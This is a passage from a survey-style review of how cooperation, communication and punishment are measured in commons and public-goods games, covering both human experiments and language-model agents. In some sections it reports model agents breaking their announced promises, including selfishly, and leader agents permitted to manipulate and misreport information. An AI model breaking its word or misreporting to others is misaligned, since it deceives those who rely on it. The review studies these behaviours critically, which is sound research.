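Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. The length of a link is 1 divided by its weight, so frequent references make agents close. Cal's direct link to Ann has a length of 1/2. The path through Dee is shorter, at 1/16 + 1/3, or about 0.40, so Dee is on the shortest path from Cal to Ann. Ann is on the shortest path for five of the twelve ordered pairs of agents, and Ben is on none. If several paths tie for shortest, each agent gets credit for the fraction of them that pass through it.

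Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to references from agents who are themselves central. Each agent's score is proportional to the sum of the references it receives, each multiplied by the score of the agent who made it:

score of v = (1/λ) × sum over all u of (references from u to v × score of u)

The constant λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of references, here 8, and the scores above are scaled so that the highest is 1. Ben receives 8 references, all from Ann, whose score is 1.00, so Ben scores 8 × 1.00 / 8 = 1.00. Dee receives 16 references but scores only 16 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.50, because they all come from Cal, whose score is 0.25 because the others rarely mention it.

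The Gini coefficient can measure how concentrated the attention is. For the four degrees above, it is 0.30, so equality is 0.70.

None of these figures distinguishes praise from blame. An agent that empties the lake will probably be mentioned often, which may be one reason why Faulkner and colleagues found no significant difference in degree between prosocial leaders and the competitive ones whom voters rarely chose. The usual interpretation of betweenness, that an agent passes on information, also doesn't fit a group discussion where everyone reads every message and nobody depends on a go-between.

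### Whether agents do what they announce

Researchers can check a promise against the move that follows it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* with nine language models in six one-round games for three to five players. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for messages that are free to send and not binding. The games included a public goods game and a fishery in which each player can catch up to five fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds three fish per player.

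The researchers supplied the announcements instead of having the models write them. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. They worked through the possible combinations of announcements, so every model faced the same temptations. Each model answered five times per scenario, and its most common answer counted as its decision.

On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by their effect on the player's own payoff and on the group's welfare, assuming that everyone else did as announced. The last column below gives how often a model broke its promise in that way when it had the chance:

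| Type | Own payoff | Group welfare | Example with three players | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | same or rises | All announce 2 fish; one catches 5, and the lake survives | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | falls | One announces a contribution of 5 tokens and gives none | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | same or falls | rises | The announcements are 5, 5 and 4 fish; one who announced 5 catches none, which saves the lake | 27.7% |
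| Sabotaging | same or falls | same or falls | All announce 3 fish; one catches 4, and the lake collapses | 19.3% |

The rates do not add up to 100%, because each is calculated over its own set of opportunities. In the public goods game, for instance, a player who gains by breaking a promise always harms the group.

The "win-win" label can apply to moves that increase inequality. In the fishery, group welfare measures only whether the lake survives, so catching 5 fish while the other two players catch 2 each counts as harmless. Equality falls from 1 to 0.78, and a welfare measure that included it could classify the same move as selfish. The label also depends on the others keeping their promises. All three players have the same win-win opportunity, and if all of them take it, they catch 15 fish against a limit of 9 and get nothing.

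The overall rate of broken promises also needs a baseline. One baseline is a player that ignores its own announcement and decides only from what the others announced. If each announcement is equally common, this player's move will differ from its announcement half the time in games with two options and five times in six in games with six options. The study has three games of each kind, so the player would break 66.7% of its promises. GPT-5-mini matches this baseline, with rounded rates of 50% in every two-option game and 83% in every six-option game, at every group size. The average of 56.6% is below the baseline, which means that the models' own announcements had some influence on their moves.

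It is also debatable whether these promises were the models' own. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break a promise it was given would probably break one it had made itself. But a model might be less likely to keep a promise it did not choose, and the instructions told it to maximise its payout. Another model reviewed the explanations for 20,428 broken promises and found that, for most models, most explanations showed little or no recognition that a promise was being broken. This fits models overlooking their announcements better than it fits deliberate deception, although a model may not state its reasons.

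### Signalling and listening

A truthful announcement can still have no effect on anyone. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes the receiving agent's behaviour.

One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

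speaker consistency = sum over all a and m of p(a, m) × log[p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m))]

Speaker consistency measures how much an agent's message reduces uncertainty about its action, not whether the message is honest. An agent that contributes in half of all rounds and always announces its move truthfully scores 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely moves. An agent that contributes just as often but always does the opposite of what it announces also scores 1 bit, because its messages predict its moves just as well. An agent that always contributes and always says so scores 0, because its action was never in doubt.

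Speaker consistency measures how well an agent's messages predict its own moves, but it does not show that the other agent uses those messages. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of reinforcement-learning agents on games with two, four or eight possible moves. The payoffs changed every round, and the agents could exchange messages before moving. The messages came to predict the sender's move, with a speaker consistency of 0.202 in the smallest games. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, speaker consistency was practically the same, at 0.198, although no information could have reached the other agent.

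The agents' messages predicted their moves because one neural network produced both. The network learned to sort situations by the move they called for, and its messages followed the same sorting as a side effect. With separate networks for messages and moves, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. A language-model agent also uses one network for both, so its messages might predict its moves even if other agents ignore them.

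The correlation between one agent's message and another's next move is an unreliable measure of listening, because both may respond to the same event. When fish run low, one agent may call for restraint and another may cut its catch because both have seen the same figures. The correlation can also miss real listening. If a message makes the receiver choose one move in half of all situations and the opposite move in the other half, the effects cancel out in the average.

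### Replaying a decision with a different message

A counterfactual test avoids both problems by keeping the situation fixed and changing only the message. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the receiver's action probabilities after the actual message with its average probabilities over all the messages the sender might have sent:

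influence = sum over all a of p(a | m, s) × log[p(a | m, s) / p(a | s)]

Here s is the receiver's situation, including its memory, and p(a | s) is the average over possible messages, weighted by how likely the sender was to send each. If there are several receivers, their results are summed.

Suppose a receiver contributes with probability 0.9 after "I will contribute" and 0.3 after "I won't", and the sender is equally likely to send either message. The receiver's average probability of contributing is then 0.6. The influence of the first message is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. If the receiver contributed with probability 0.6 after either message, the influence would be 0, however truthful the messages were.

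Lowe and colleagues applied a similar test to their agents. Changing the message made almost no difference to the receiver's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for sending influential messages in Cleanup and the apple-picking game Harvest. For most of training, these groups earned more than groups without that reward. Influence was above average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so an average over a whole run can hide the few moments when messages matter. Agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that the messages were useful to their recipients, though agents that had learned better might have both listened more and earned more. Because the agents met repeatedly, a sender that misled others would lose its influence, but in a single encounter an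 influential message could just as well be misleading.

Researchers have since adapted these tests to language models. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds each. They used four small open models and measured switching, which is how often an agent changes its move from one round to the next. To test the effect of the latest message, they took decisions from finished games, replaced only that message and recalculated the probability of each move. The table shows how many percentage points each version took off the expected switching rate, compared with no message:

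| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching as much as the real message did, so the content seems to have mattered little. For Qwen, the real message had a larger effect than unrelated text. For Granite, the partner's message had almost no effect compared with silence, but it reduced switching by 10 points compared with unrelated text under the partner's name. Part of that difference may arise because an irrelevant reply is disruptive.

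*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), which tests how messages affect the safety of language-model agents, uses a wider set of comparisons. The agent receives the original message, no message, neutral text of the same length in words, or the original message under a different sender's name. In a fifth condition, the message arrives only after the agent has committed to its action, so any apparent effect on that action must have another cause.

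One such cause is chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) measures this in Werewolf, a game in which players vote on whom to eliminate. Replaying decisions with the text unchanged altered 14–16% of the votes, so if rewriting a message changes 15% of votes, the rewrite may have had no effect. In that study, making messages more or less polite changed neither the votes nor how much the other agents trusted the speaker.

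These tests detect listening only if it changes what an agent does. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of languages that agents develop themselves, uses a broader definition, under which an agent that considers a message and rejects it has also listened. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts the measures of signalling, listening and causal influence to language models that pass each other their internal numerical states instead of readable messages.

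### From a message to an outcome

A message that clearly changes the next move may not change how the game ends. A plea for restraint that cuts one catch by 2 tons could save a lake that is about to collapse or make no difference to a full one. A replay with a fixed history cannot show which, because it stops before the other agents respond. It can also miss effects that build up. Over whole games, Lorè and colleagues found that messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points, though the latest message alone had almost no effect in the replays. The difference must come from earlier messages, from the agent's own messages or from the history of play that these messages helped to create.

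Counting messages across many runs also does not show whether talk caused an outcome. A group whose lake is shrinking has more to discuss than one whose lake is full, so the groups that talk most may do worst even if talking helps them. Researchers have to run whole games with and without talk to measure its effect.

However, switching off a channel can change more than the flow of information. Where messages use up turns, it leaves agents more time to work. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents trained with a channel may fail when it goes blank, even if the messages were useless, because they have never encountered a blank channel before. In the replays of Lorè and colleagues, unrelated text was enough to change some models' behaviour. A third set of runs, in which agents receive neutral text of the same length, would help separate the effect of what agents tell each other from the effect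 of having extra text to read.

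## Talk and punishment as rules

Researchers compared whole games with and without talk long before language models could play them. They often also tested a rule that let players pay to fine each other. Every fine reduces the group's earnings, while talking has little effect on them, so the comparison between the two rules depends on whether the welfare measure deducts the fines.

### Talk and fines in a laboratory commons

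*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested talk alone, punishment alone and the two together with human players. In its common-pool resource game, eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens a round and divided them between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. Every round started afresh, so the group could not deplete the resource over time.

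The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later summarised these experiments. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives the best total investment in the resource as 36 tokens and the total that self-interested players would reach as 64. The return is a quadratic function of investment, so the first number is enough to work out the welfare measure. If the group invests X tokens, its gain over investing everything privately, as a share of the largest possible gain, is

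yield = X × (72 − X) / 1,296

The yield is 100% at 36 tokens and 39.5% at 64, in line with the 39% that Ostrom reports. Above 72 tokens it is negative, meaning the group would have earned more by leaving the resource alone. The lowest yield eight people can produce with 10 tokens each is −49%. With 25 tokens each, they could invest 200 and produce a yield of −1,975%, so a larger endowment lets each player do far more damage.

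These are the average yields for groups with 25 tokens per person:

| Rule | Yield before fees and fines | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no punishment | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Punishment only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, punishment imposed | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, punishment adopted by vote | 93% | 90% |

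Players who punished paid a fee and their targets paid a fine. With punishment alone, the yield rose by 16 points but fees and fines took 28, leaving groups with less than half the yield of those that could neither talk nor punish. When groups could punish after a single discussion, fees and fines took 18 points, but the remaining yield of 67% was still higher than the 55% reached with a single discussion alone. Groups that could talk before every round but could not punish did better, at 73%.

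The last row covers only the groups that voted for punishment, and people willing to do that may have been more cooperative to begin with. Some of the difference between 67% and 90% could come from this selection rather than from the vote, so the row is weaker evidence for letting groups choose their own penalties than it first appears.

The first row's figure of 21% for the yield without talk or punishment also conflicts with Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), which cites the same 1994 book for these experiments but gives −3%. Punishment alone lowered the yield by 12 percentage points if the baseline is 21%, but raised it by 12 if the baseline is −3%. The 2002 chapter sets the 21% beside the results for punishment, so it is probably the right comparison, but the conclusion that punishment alone made people worse off depends on it. The advantage of talk is large on either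 baseline.

All these yields are group totals. They account for the cost of punishing, which many later studies leave out, but they do not show how that cost was divided among individuals. Players mostly fined those who had invested heavily in the resource. Ostrom adds that some players seemed to fine people they suspected of having fined them.

### Why talk worked for people

Game theory gives little reason to expect any of this from talk, because nobody enforced the agreements and each person still chose in private. According to Ostrom, groups usually worked out which total investment would earn the most, then agreed on each person's share. Groups that met before every round also used the meetings to scold whoever had broken the agreement, although they didn't know who it was. Players broke their agreements in 25% of cases after a single discussion and in 13% when they could talk repeatedly.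 In the groups that voted for punishment, the rate was 4%.

Two other experiments described by Ostrom suggest that working out the best joint strategy was the least important part of talking. Moir (1995) told players which joint strategy would earn the group the most, and they changed their behaviour for only one round. Isaac, McCue and Plott (1985) did the same in a public goods game and saw no change. Apparently, people still need to hear the others commit to the best plan even when they already know what it is.

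The temptation to cheat also matters. Repeated discussion raised the yield from 34% to 99% when each person had 10 tokens, but the yield reached only 73% when each had 25. When players had to pay for the chance to talk, the yield was still about 80%, compared with 34% without talk.

Later experiments found more benefit from talk than from punishment. Janssen and colleagues (2010) had people steer figures around a screen to collect tokens that grow back, much as the agents of Perolat and colleagues collect apples. A news report gives the main result in its title, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Punishment without talk did not increase the harvest, even before subtracting the cost of punishing. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a game where, as in Ostrom's, returns are not proportional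 to what players put in. They found that punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not the players could also talk. Talk was significantly more effective than punishment, and they judged punishment unnecessary, which conflicts with the gain that Ostrom reports from combining the two.

A meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet (2010) found a large positive effect of communication on cooperation. The effect was stronger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages, and language-model agents normally communicate only in writing.

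### When punishment pays for itself

Punishment has a better record in public goods games. Fehr and Gächter showed in 2000 that people will pay to punish free-riders and that contributions rise when they can. Contributions don't reflect the cost of punishing, so Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared earnings in short and long games. Players in groups of three each received 20 tokens per round and played for 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. In the short games, the costs of punishing outweighed the benefits. In the long games, groups with punishment earned more than those without it, and Reason magazine quotes the researchers as saying that the costs "become negligible".

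The six-player public goods round shows how the length of the game can reverse the result. Suppose a group with one free-rider spends three tokens on punishment in each of the first five rounds, which costs it 12 tokens a round, and the free-rider then contributes fully for the rest of the game. The group has lost 60 tokens by round 5 and gains 5 a round after that, so it breaks even in round 17:

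| Length of game | Effect on total contributions | Effect on the group's net earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | none | −60 |
| 10 rounds | +50 | −35 |
| 17 rounds | +120 | 0 |
| 50 rounds | +450 | +165 |

An experimenter who stopped after ten rounds would correctly report more cooperation and lower welfare. But ten rounds would be too few for this group, and so would twelve, the usual length of the fishery.

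National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that average net earnings in the long games fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round, when some people tried their luck and others punished without fear of the consequences. Gächter argued that real relationships seldom have such a fixed end. The fall barely affects a total over 50 rounds, but most simulations with AI agents also have a fixed last round, and a similar fall would affect a total over ten or twelve rounds far more.

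For punishment to come to cost little, players have to see who free-rode. When they see one another's contributions only imperfectly, they can keep punishing throughout the game and end with lower net earnings than groups without punishment. Players also have to punish free-riders rather than cooperators, but Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods experiments with participants from 16 places and found that people widely punished those who had cooperated. Finally, the targets have to accept the punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players have a richer set of punishment strategies.

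Neither the contribution rate nor the group's net earnings show who punished. In the public goods round with three punishers, each punisher ends with 11.5 tokens, while the two contributors who did not punish end with 12.5. Economists call leaving punishment to others second-order free-riding, because enforcement is itself a public good. To detect it, a study needs to record each player's spending on punishment. It can then apply the equality measure that Wei and colleagues used for cleaning.

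### Taking talk away from language-model agents

In the best-known test of talk between language models, Piatti and colleagues (2024) removed the monthly discussion from GovSim for the four models whose groups had survived in more than 10% of runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Without discussion, the agents' overuse of the resource rose by 22%.

That figure could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. With discussion, the four models' over-usage averaged 23.6%, so a relative increase of 22% would bring it to 29%, while an increase of 22 percentage points would bring it to 46%. The paper's introduction gives the benefit of talk as 21%, which fits percentage points better, since reversing a relative increase of 22% takes a cut of only 18%. The choice of models favours talk somewhat. They were selected for doing well with discussion, so a model that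 did better without it would probably have been excluded before the test.

Piatti and colleagues report this result only for over-usage, so the comparison covers one aspect of welfare and does not measure equity. It does not show how many more months the groups survived because they could talk, how much more fish they caught, or whether they shared the catch more evenly.

Like the people in Ostrom's laboratory, the agents mostly agreed on catch limits at or below the sustainable level. But they almost never scolded each other, which Ostrom thought was important in human groups. Only about 1% of their remarks fell into the category that covers punishing others for breaking norms and making excuses for one's own behaviour.

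Information also seems to have helped the models more than it helped people. In another test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory giving the most that every agent could catch without shrinking the stock. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. Moir's human players had barely responded to similar information. One likely reason for the difference is that the models of 2024 could not calculate the limit themselves. When asked to choose a catch on their own, they chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Talk may have helped them mainly because one agent got the arithmetic right and told the others. However, the agents in this test could also discuss the new information, so the test does not separate the effect of knowing the limit from the effect of any agreement they made.

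If that explanation is right, the benefit of talk should shrink as models improve, at least in a game this simple. Over-usage was close to zero in all of Rehm's runs with newer models, which leaves almost nothing for discussion to reduce. But those agents could all talk, so the runs don't show that they would have done equally well without talking. Repeating the 2024 test with current models would require a harder game or a finer measure, such as overshoot.

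GovSim agents can talk to each other but have no way to punish. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined, which was told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others.

| Measure | Ordinary groups | Groups with a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Survival time (months) | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
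| Equality | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Gains fell by nearly half on average, although in one run the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less and the resource recovered. Part of the fall in equality came from the newcomer missing three months of harvests, not from greed. If it had joined a steady fishery and caught as much as the others each month, it would have had nine months of catches to their twelve, and equality would have been 0.96. The rest of the drop, down to 0.72, must come from how the agents behaved or from early collapses.

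### Giving agents the power to punish

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, compared a commons game with and without punishment across 41 open-weight models. Ten agents, all running the same model, form two groups of five and share a pool of 100 tokens. Each takes between 0 and 10. What remains in the pool triples, and the ten agents divide it equally:

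payoff = own extraction + 3 × what remains / 10

An agent that takes one more token loses 0.3 from its own share, for a net gain of 0.7, while all ten agents together lose 2. Each agent earns 30 if nobody takes anything and 10 if everybody takes 10. In the second version, agents can also spend tokens to punish members of their own group, and each token spent takes 2 from the target.

In theory, that is enough to deter overuse. An agent gains 7 by taking the full 10 tokens instead of none, but loses 8 if each of the four other members of its group spends one token to punish it. However, agents cannot punish members of the other group, who still profit from their restraint.

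Being able to punish did not bring agents closer to the best outcome for all. On a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the outcome expected from pure self-interest, play was about 0.05 further from 0 with punishment than without it. This amounts to roughly half a token more per agent per round, so the ten agents lose about 10 tokens in total.

The main measure here is extraction, so that estimate leaves out the tokens agents spent on punishing and lost when punished. Each token spent on punishment removes 3 from the group, and each token of extraction it prevents returns 2. Since extraction did not fall overall, punishment can only have reduced net welfare further, by an amount that depends on how often the agents used it. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens also did not measure how evenly the losses were spread. Their game had no discussion phase, so it corresponds to Ostrom's punishment-only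 condition, and its result is in the same direction as Ostrom's.

### Norms backed by punishment

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues gave agents both a way to agree on a norm and a way to punish. Their agents fish from a shared stock without being told how catches affect it. Each round, every agent proposes a short norm in words, and the group votes on the proposals. Agents also see how some of their peers have fared and can pay to punish one of them. An agent's wealth changes as follows:

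new wealth = old wealth + catch − food − cost of punishing − fines received

The punisher and the target both pay. Of the study's two measures, efficiency depends only on the catch, and survival time reflects the payments only when they starve an agent, which ends the run. A fine can protect the fishery by discouraging overfishing, but it can also end the run by starving the agent that pays it. Survival time combines these two effects. The study also has no measure of equality that would show whether the poorest agents paid most of the fines.

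The evidence that punishment itself sustained cooperation comes from simple programs that follow fixed rules, not from language models. When the researchers disabled punishment in round 15, these programs depleted the stock faster. Heavier fines generally prolonged survival when the stock regrew at a moderate rate. All the language-model groups in the main comparisons could punish throughout.

For language models, the researchers switched off the other two mechanisms instead, using three models and a limit of 50 rounds:

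| What the agents had | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Voted norm only | 27.1 |
| Voted norm and news of peers' results | about 23 |
| News of peers' results only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The second figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.0. Agreeing on a norm helped most. Seeing how others had fared added nothing on average, perhaps because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most. Results also differed widely between models. With the voted norm alone, groups run by GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups run by the other two models averaged 32.3.

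Agents in this experiment do not converse. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues chose one proposal and one vote per round because free discussion needs many more calls to the model. They analysed how similar the content of the agents' norms became but did not count how often agents obeyed the norm they had adopted. So longer survival could mean that the agents followed a good norm, or that writing one prompted them to think about the stock.

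### Letting agents choose whether to live with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents play a public goods game. In each round, an agent first chooses between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish each other and one whose members cannot, then decides how much to contribute. Some models built up high cooperation and kept it, while others wavered, cooperated less over time or stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Reasoning models free-rode more than several ordinary ones. In the six games studied by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, however, reasoning versions were on average no further from the best outcome than ordinary versions.

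Agents' choice of group shows whether they will accept a rule that could be used against them, but it also makes the two groups hard to compare. Suppose three agents always contribute everything and three others always contribute nothing. If the first three join the group with sanctions and the others join the group without, the contribution rates are 100% and 0%, although the sanctions have changed nobody's behaviour. To measure the effect of the rule, an experimenter has to assign agents to groups at random, or compare a whole population that has the choice with one that does not. Welfare should also be measured across the whole population, since a sanctioning group may do well partly by driving free-riders into the other group.

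Who pays for sanctions influences whether people want them. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran had people vote on whether to have formal sanctions by a central authority, informal punishment of one another, or no sanctions. Most groups adopted the formal scheme when its penalties were large enough to deter free-riding and it cost only 10% of the surplus that cooperation could produce. The cost of the formal scheme is known in advance, whereas the cost of informal punishment depends on how often members use it.

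### The incentive that is best for welfare

An institution that pays for incentives spares the players the cost, but it still needs funding. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the institution's spending from the players' total payoff. The study analyses mathematically a population of N players who tend to copy those who earn more. In the simpler of its two games, a cooperator pays c to give another player a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing.

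The institution spends θ on each cooperator as a reward, which raises that player's payoff by a × θ, or θ on each defector as a punishment, which lowers it by a × θ. (The two can differ in efficiency, but here both have the same a.) When i players cooperate, welfare is

with rewards: i × [b − c − (1 − a) × θ]

with punishment: i × (b − c) − (N − i) × (1 + a) × θ

A reward is mostly a transfer, so it reduces welfare only by the amount lost in the transfer, but the institution has to pay it to every cooperator. Punishment both spends the institution's money and destroys payoff, but only while there are defectors to punish.

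Either incentive makes cooperation the better-paid strategy once a × θ exceeds c + b/(N − 1). The long-run frequency of cooperation is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × [(N − 1) × (a × θ − c) − b]))

where β is how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. This frequency keeps rising with θ and never quite reaches 1, so the goal of maximising cooperation would justify unlimited spending. Welfare with rewards behaves differently if a is below 1, because each increase in the reward wastes a little more on every cooperator.

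The table below shows this for 100 players with b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, as in one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, and β = 0.1. Welfare is the long-run average per player, assuming players rarely try a new strategy, and its maximum is 1.

| Spending per targeted player (θ) | Cooperation | Welfare with rewards | Welfare with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.08 | −1.52 |
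| 1.5 | 86% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 1.7 | 97% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 99.7% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | almost 100% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With rewards, welfare peaks at a reward of about 1.7. Raising the reward to 3.0 secures the last 3% of cooperation but lowers welfare by more than a third. Weak punishment does the most harm, because it fails to change behaviour and the institution has to punish nearly everyone. Strong punishment does very little harm, because hardly anyone defects.

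Nguyen and colleagues agree that an incentive chosen to promote cooperation can be the wrong one for welfare, but they are far less favourable to punishment, because by their measure the best level of it is often zero. If rewards and punishments are equally efficient, rewards do better in a population of 100 whenever a is at least 0.087.

The two results disagree because they count welfare over different periods. The table averages welfare over the long run, when the population is almost always in full cooperation or full defection. Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only over the steps in which cooperators and defectors are both present. Punishment reduces payoffs during those steps, and their measure leaves out the time afterwards, when the threat of punishment reduces no one's payoff.

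Adding up welfare in this way also produces higher totals when the transition is slower. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best incentive is either zero or close to the level at which cooperation and defection have equal payoffs. At exactly that level, 100 players take about 1,035 steps to settle on one strategy. They take about 570 if cooperation has the higher payoff and players respond very strongly to payoffs. The slow case averages slightly fewer cooperators per step (50 against 54), but its total over all steps is much larger. Part of the peak in welfare therefore reflects the length of the transition rather than the players' welfare at each step.

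Neither calculation covers equity or talk, and both assume that the institution punishes only defectors and that nobody retaliates. In the laboratory, people sometimes punished cooperators and sometimes retaliated. In Ostrom's groups without discussion, fees and fines still consumed 28 points of yield, whereas the threat in the last row of the table costs nothing.

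## Elections, unequal power and voted laws

Talk and peer punishment leave every member with the same powers. Other rules give one member a special position or let a majority bind everyone. In 2026, researchers tested several such rules on language-model agents that share a resource. Some groups elected a leader, some had a boss or a king, and some wrote laws and voted on them.

### Elected leaders and fixed ones

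Faulkner and colleagues added leaders to the GovSim fishery in a simulation called AgentElect. A run lasts at most six cycles, and most groups have eight agents. Every leader or candidate has one of four personalities, written into its instructions. An altruistic agent puts others first even when that leaves it worse off, and a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, itself included. An individualistic agent cares only about its own catch, and a competitive one also wants the others to do worse.

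In a group with a fixed leader, one agent has a personality and leads throughout, while the other seven are neutral. In an elected group, four candidates write agendas each cycle and four neutral agents vote on them. A group without a leader has eight neutral agents. Only the leader sees every agent's true catch, which it reports to the group, honestly or not. The instructions ask agents to be honest in half of the runs and allow them to conceal their reasoning and manipulate information in the other half.

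Faulkner and colleagues report that, over all 640 runs, elected leaders raised welfare, measured as the group's total catch, by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. Compared with fixed leaders, the gains were 16.7% and 35.5%. These figures are hard to reproduce from the published results, which cover eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction. Averaging catch and survival time over the eight combinations, then comparing elected leaders with no leader, gives gains of 43% and 58%. Calculating the percentage gains for each combination first, then averaging them, gives 45% and 122%.

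These averages also combine very different results:

| Groups | Leader | Total catch (tons) | Survival time (cycles) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, honest | none | 100 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| | elected | 161 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents, honest | none | 114 | 5.9 | 0.65 |
| | elected | 213 | 5.7 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents, free to deceive | none | 127 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| | elected | 133 | 3.3 | 0.63 |

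In the large GPT-4.1 groups, elections kept the lake from collapsing. Without a leader, every run collapsed in the first cycle, and equality was high because the agents had taken similar amounts. Gemini's leaderless groups rarely collapsed, but they caught little. Elections nearly doubled their catch without making the lake last longer. In the third comparison, elections barely changed the catch or the survival time, and equality fell by 0.22.

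### The mix of candidates

Elected groups were less equal than groups with fixed leaders in seven of the eight combinations. Faulkner and colleagues call this an "Equality Paradox", since the same groups usually had higher welfare. The results for eight honest GPT-4o agents show where it comes from. The last column multiplies the averages to give Sen's measure:

| Leadership | Total catch | Survival time | E | Total × E |
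|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 90 |
| Fixed leader, average of four types | 167.2 | 3.8 | 0.85 | 142 |
| Fixed prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 214 |
| Fixed altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 | 0.90 | 164 |
| Fixed individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 125 |
| Fixed competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 79 |
| Elected leader, average of three mixes | 178.6 | 4.5 | 0.79 | 141 |
| Elected, no competitive candidate | 185.5 | 5.6 | 0.91 | 169 |
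| Elected, one candidate of each type | 179.4 | 3.9 | 0.75 | 135 |
| Elected, competitive-leaning mix | 170.7 | 3.9 | 0.72 | 123 |

Elected and fixed leaders score about the same on Sen's measure on average, and a fixed prosocial leader scores much higher than both. Groups that held elections without a competitive candidate were about as equal as groups under a fixed altruist, and they were more equal than groups with one candidate of each type in all eight combinations.

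Candidates fish whether or not they win, so an elected group always contains four agents instructed to value catches differently, while a group with a fixed leader contains only one such agent. Faulkner and colleagues suspect that this diversity makes catches less equal, because competitive agents take more than their share and altruists take less.

When honest Gemini agents had the competitive-leaning mix of candidates, all ten runs lasted six cycles. The competitive candidate caught 7.2 tons per cycle, the two individualistic ones 4.6 each and the prosocial one 3.7, which leaves about 3.9 for each of the four neutral agents. Those eight averages give an E of 0.89, almost the same as the reported 0.88. If the competitive candidate had caught 4.6 tons like the individualistic ones, E would have been 0.95. Most of the inequality therefore comes from the personalities the researchers assigned,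 and none of the inequality requires an election.

Elected leaders' welfare advantage over fixed leaders also depends on which fixed leaders the average includes. A quarter of the fixed-leader runs had a competitive leader, who took 35 tons per cycle and nearly always destroyed the lake at once. Without those runs, the average catch under GPT-4o's fixed leaders rises to 189 tons, above the 179 under elected leaders. Elections may still be the better rule for a group that does not know its potential leaders' personalities, because voters avoided the competitive candidates. It remains unclear whether voting helps a group that would have had a good leader anyway.

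The existing comparisons change the population along with the rule, so they don't isolate the effect of voting. To do that, an experimenter could keep the same four candidates in the lake and appoint one of them at random. Comparing these groups with elected ones would show the effect of the choice of leader, and a group with the same four personalities but no leader would show the effect of leadership itself.

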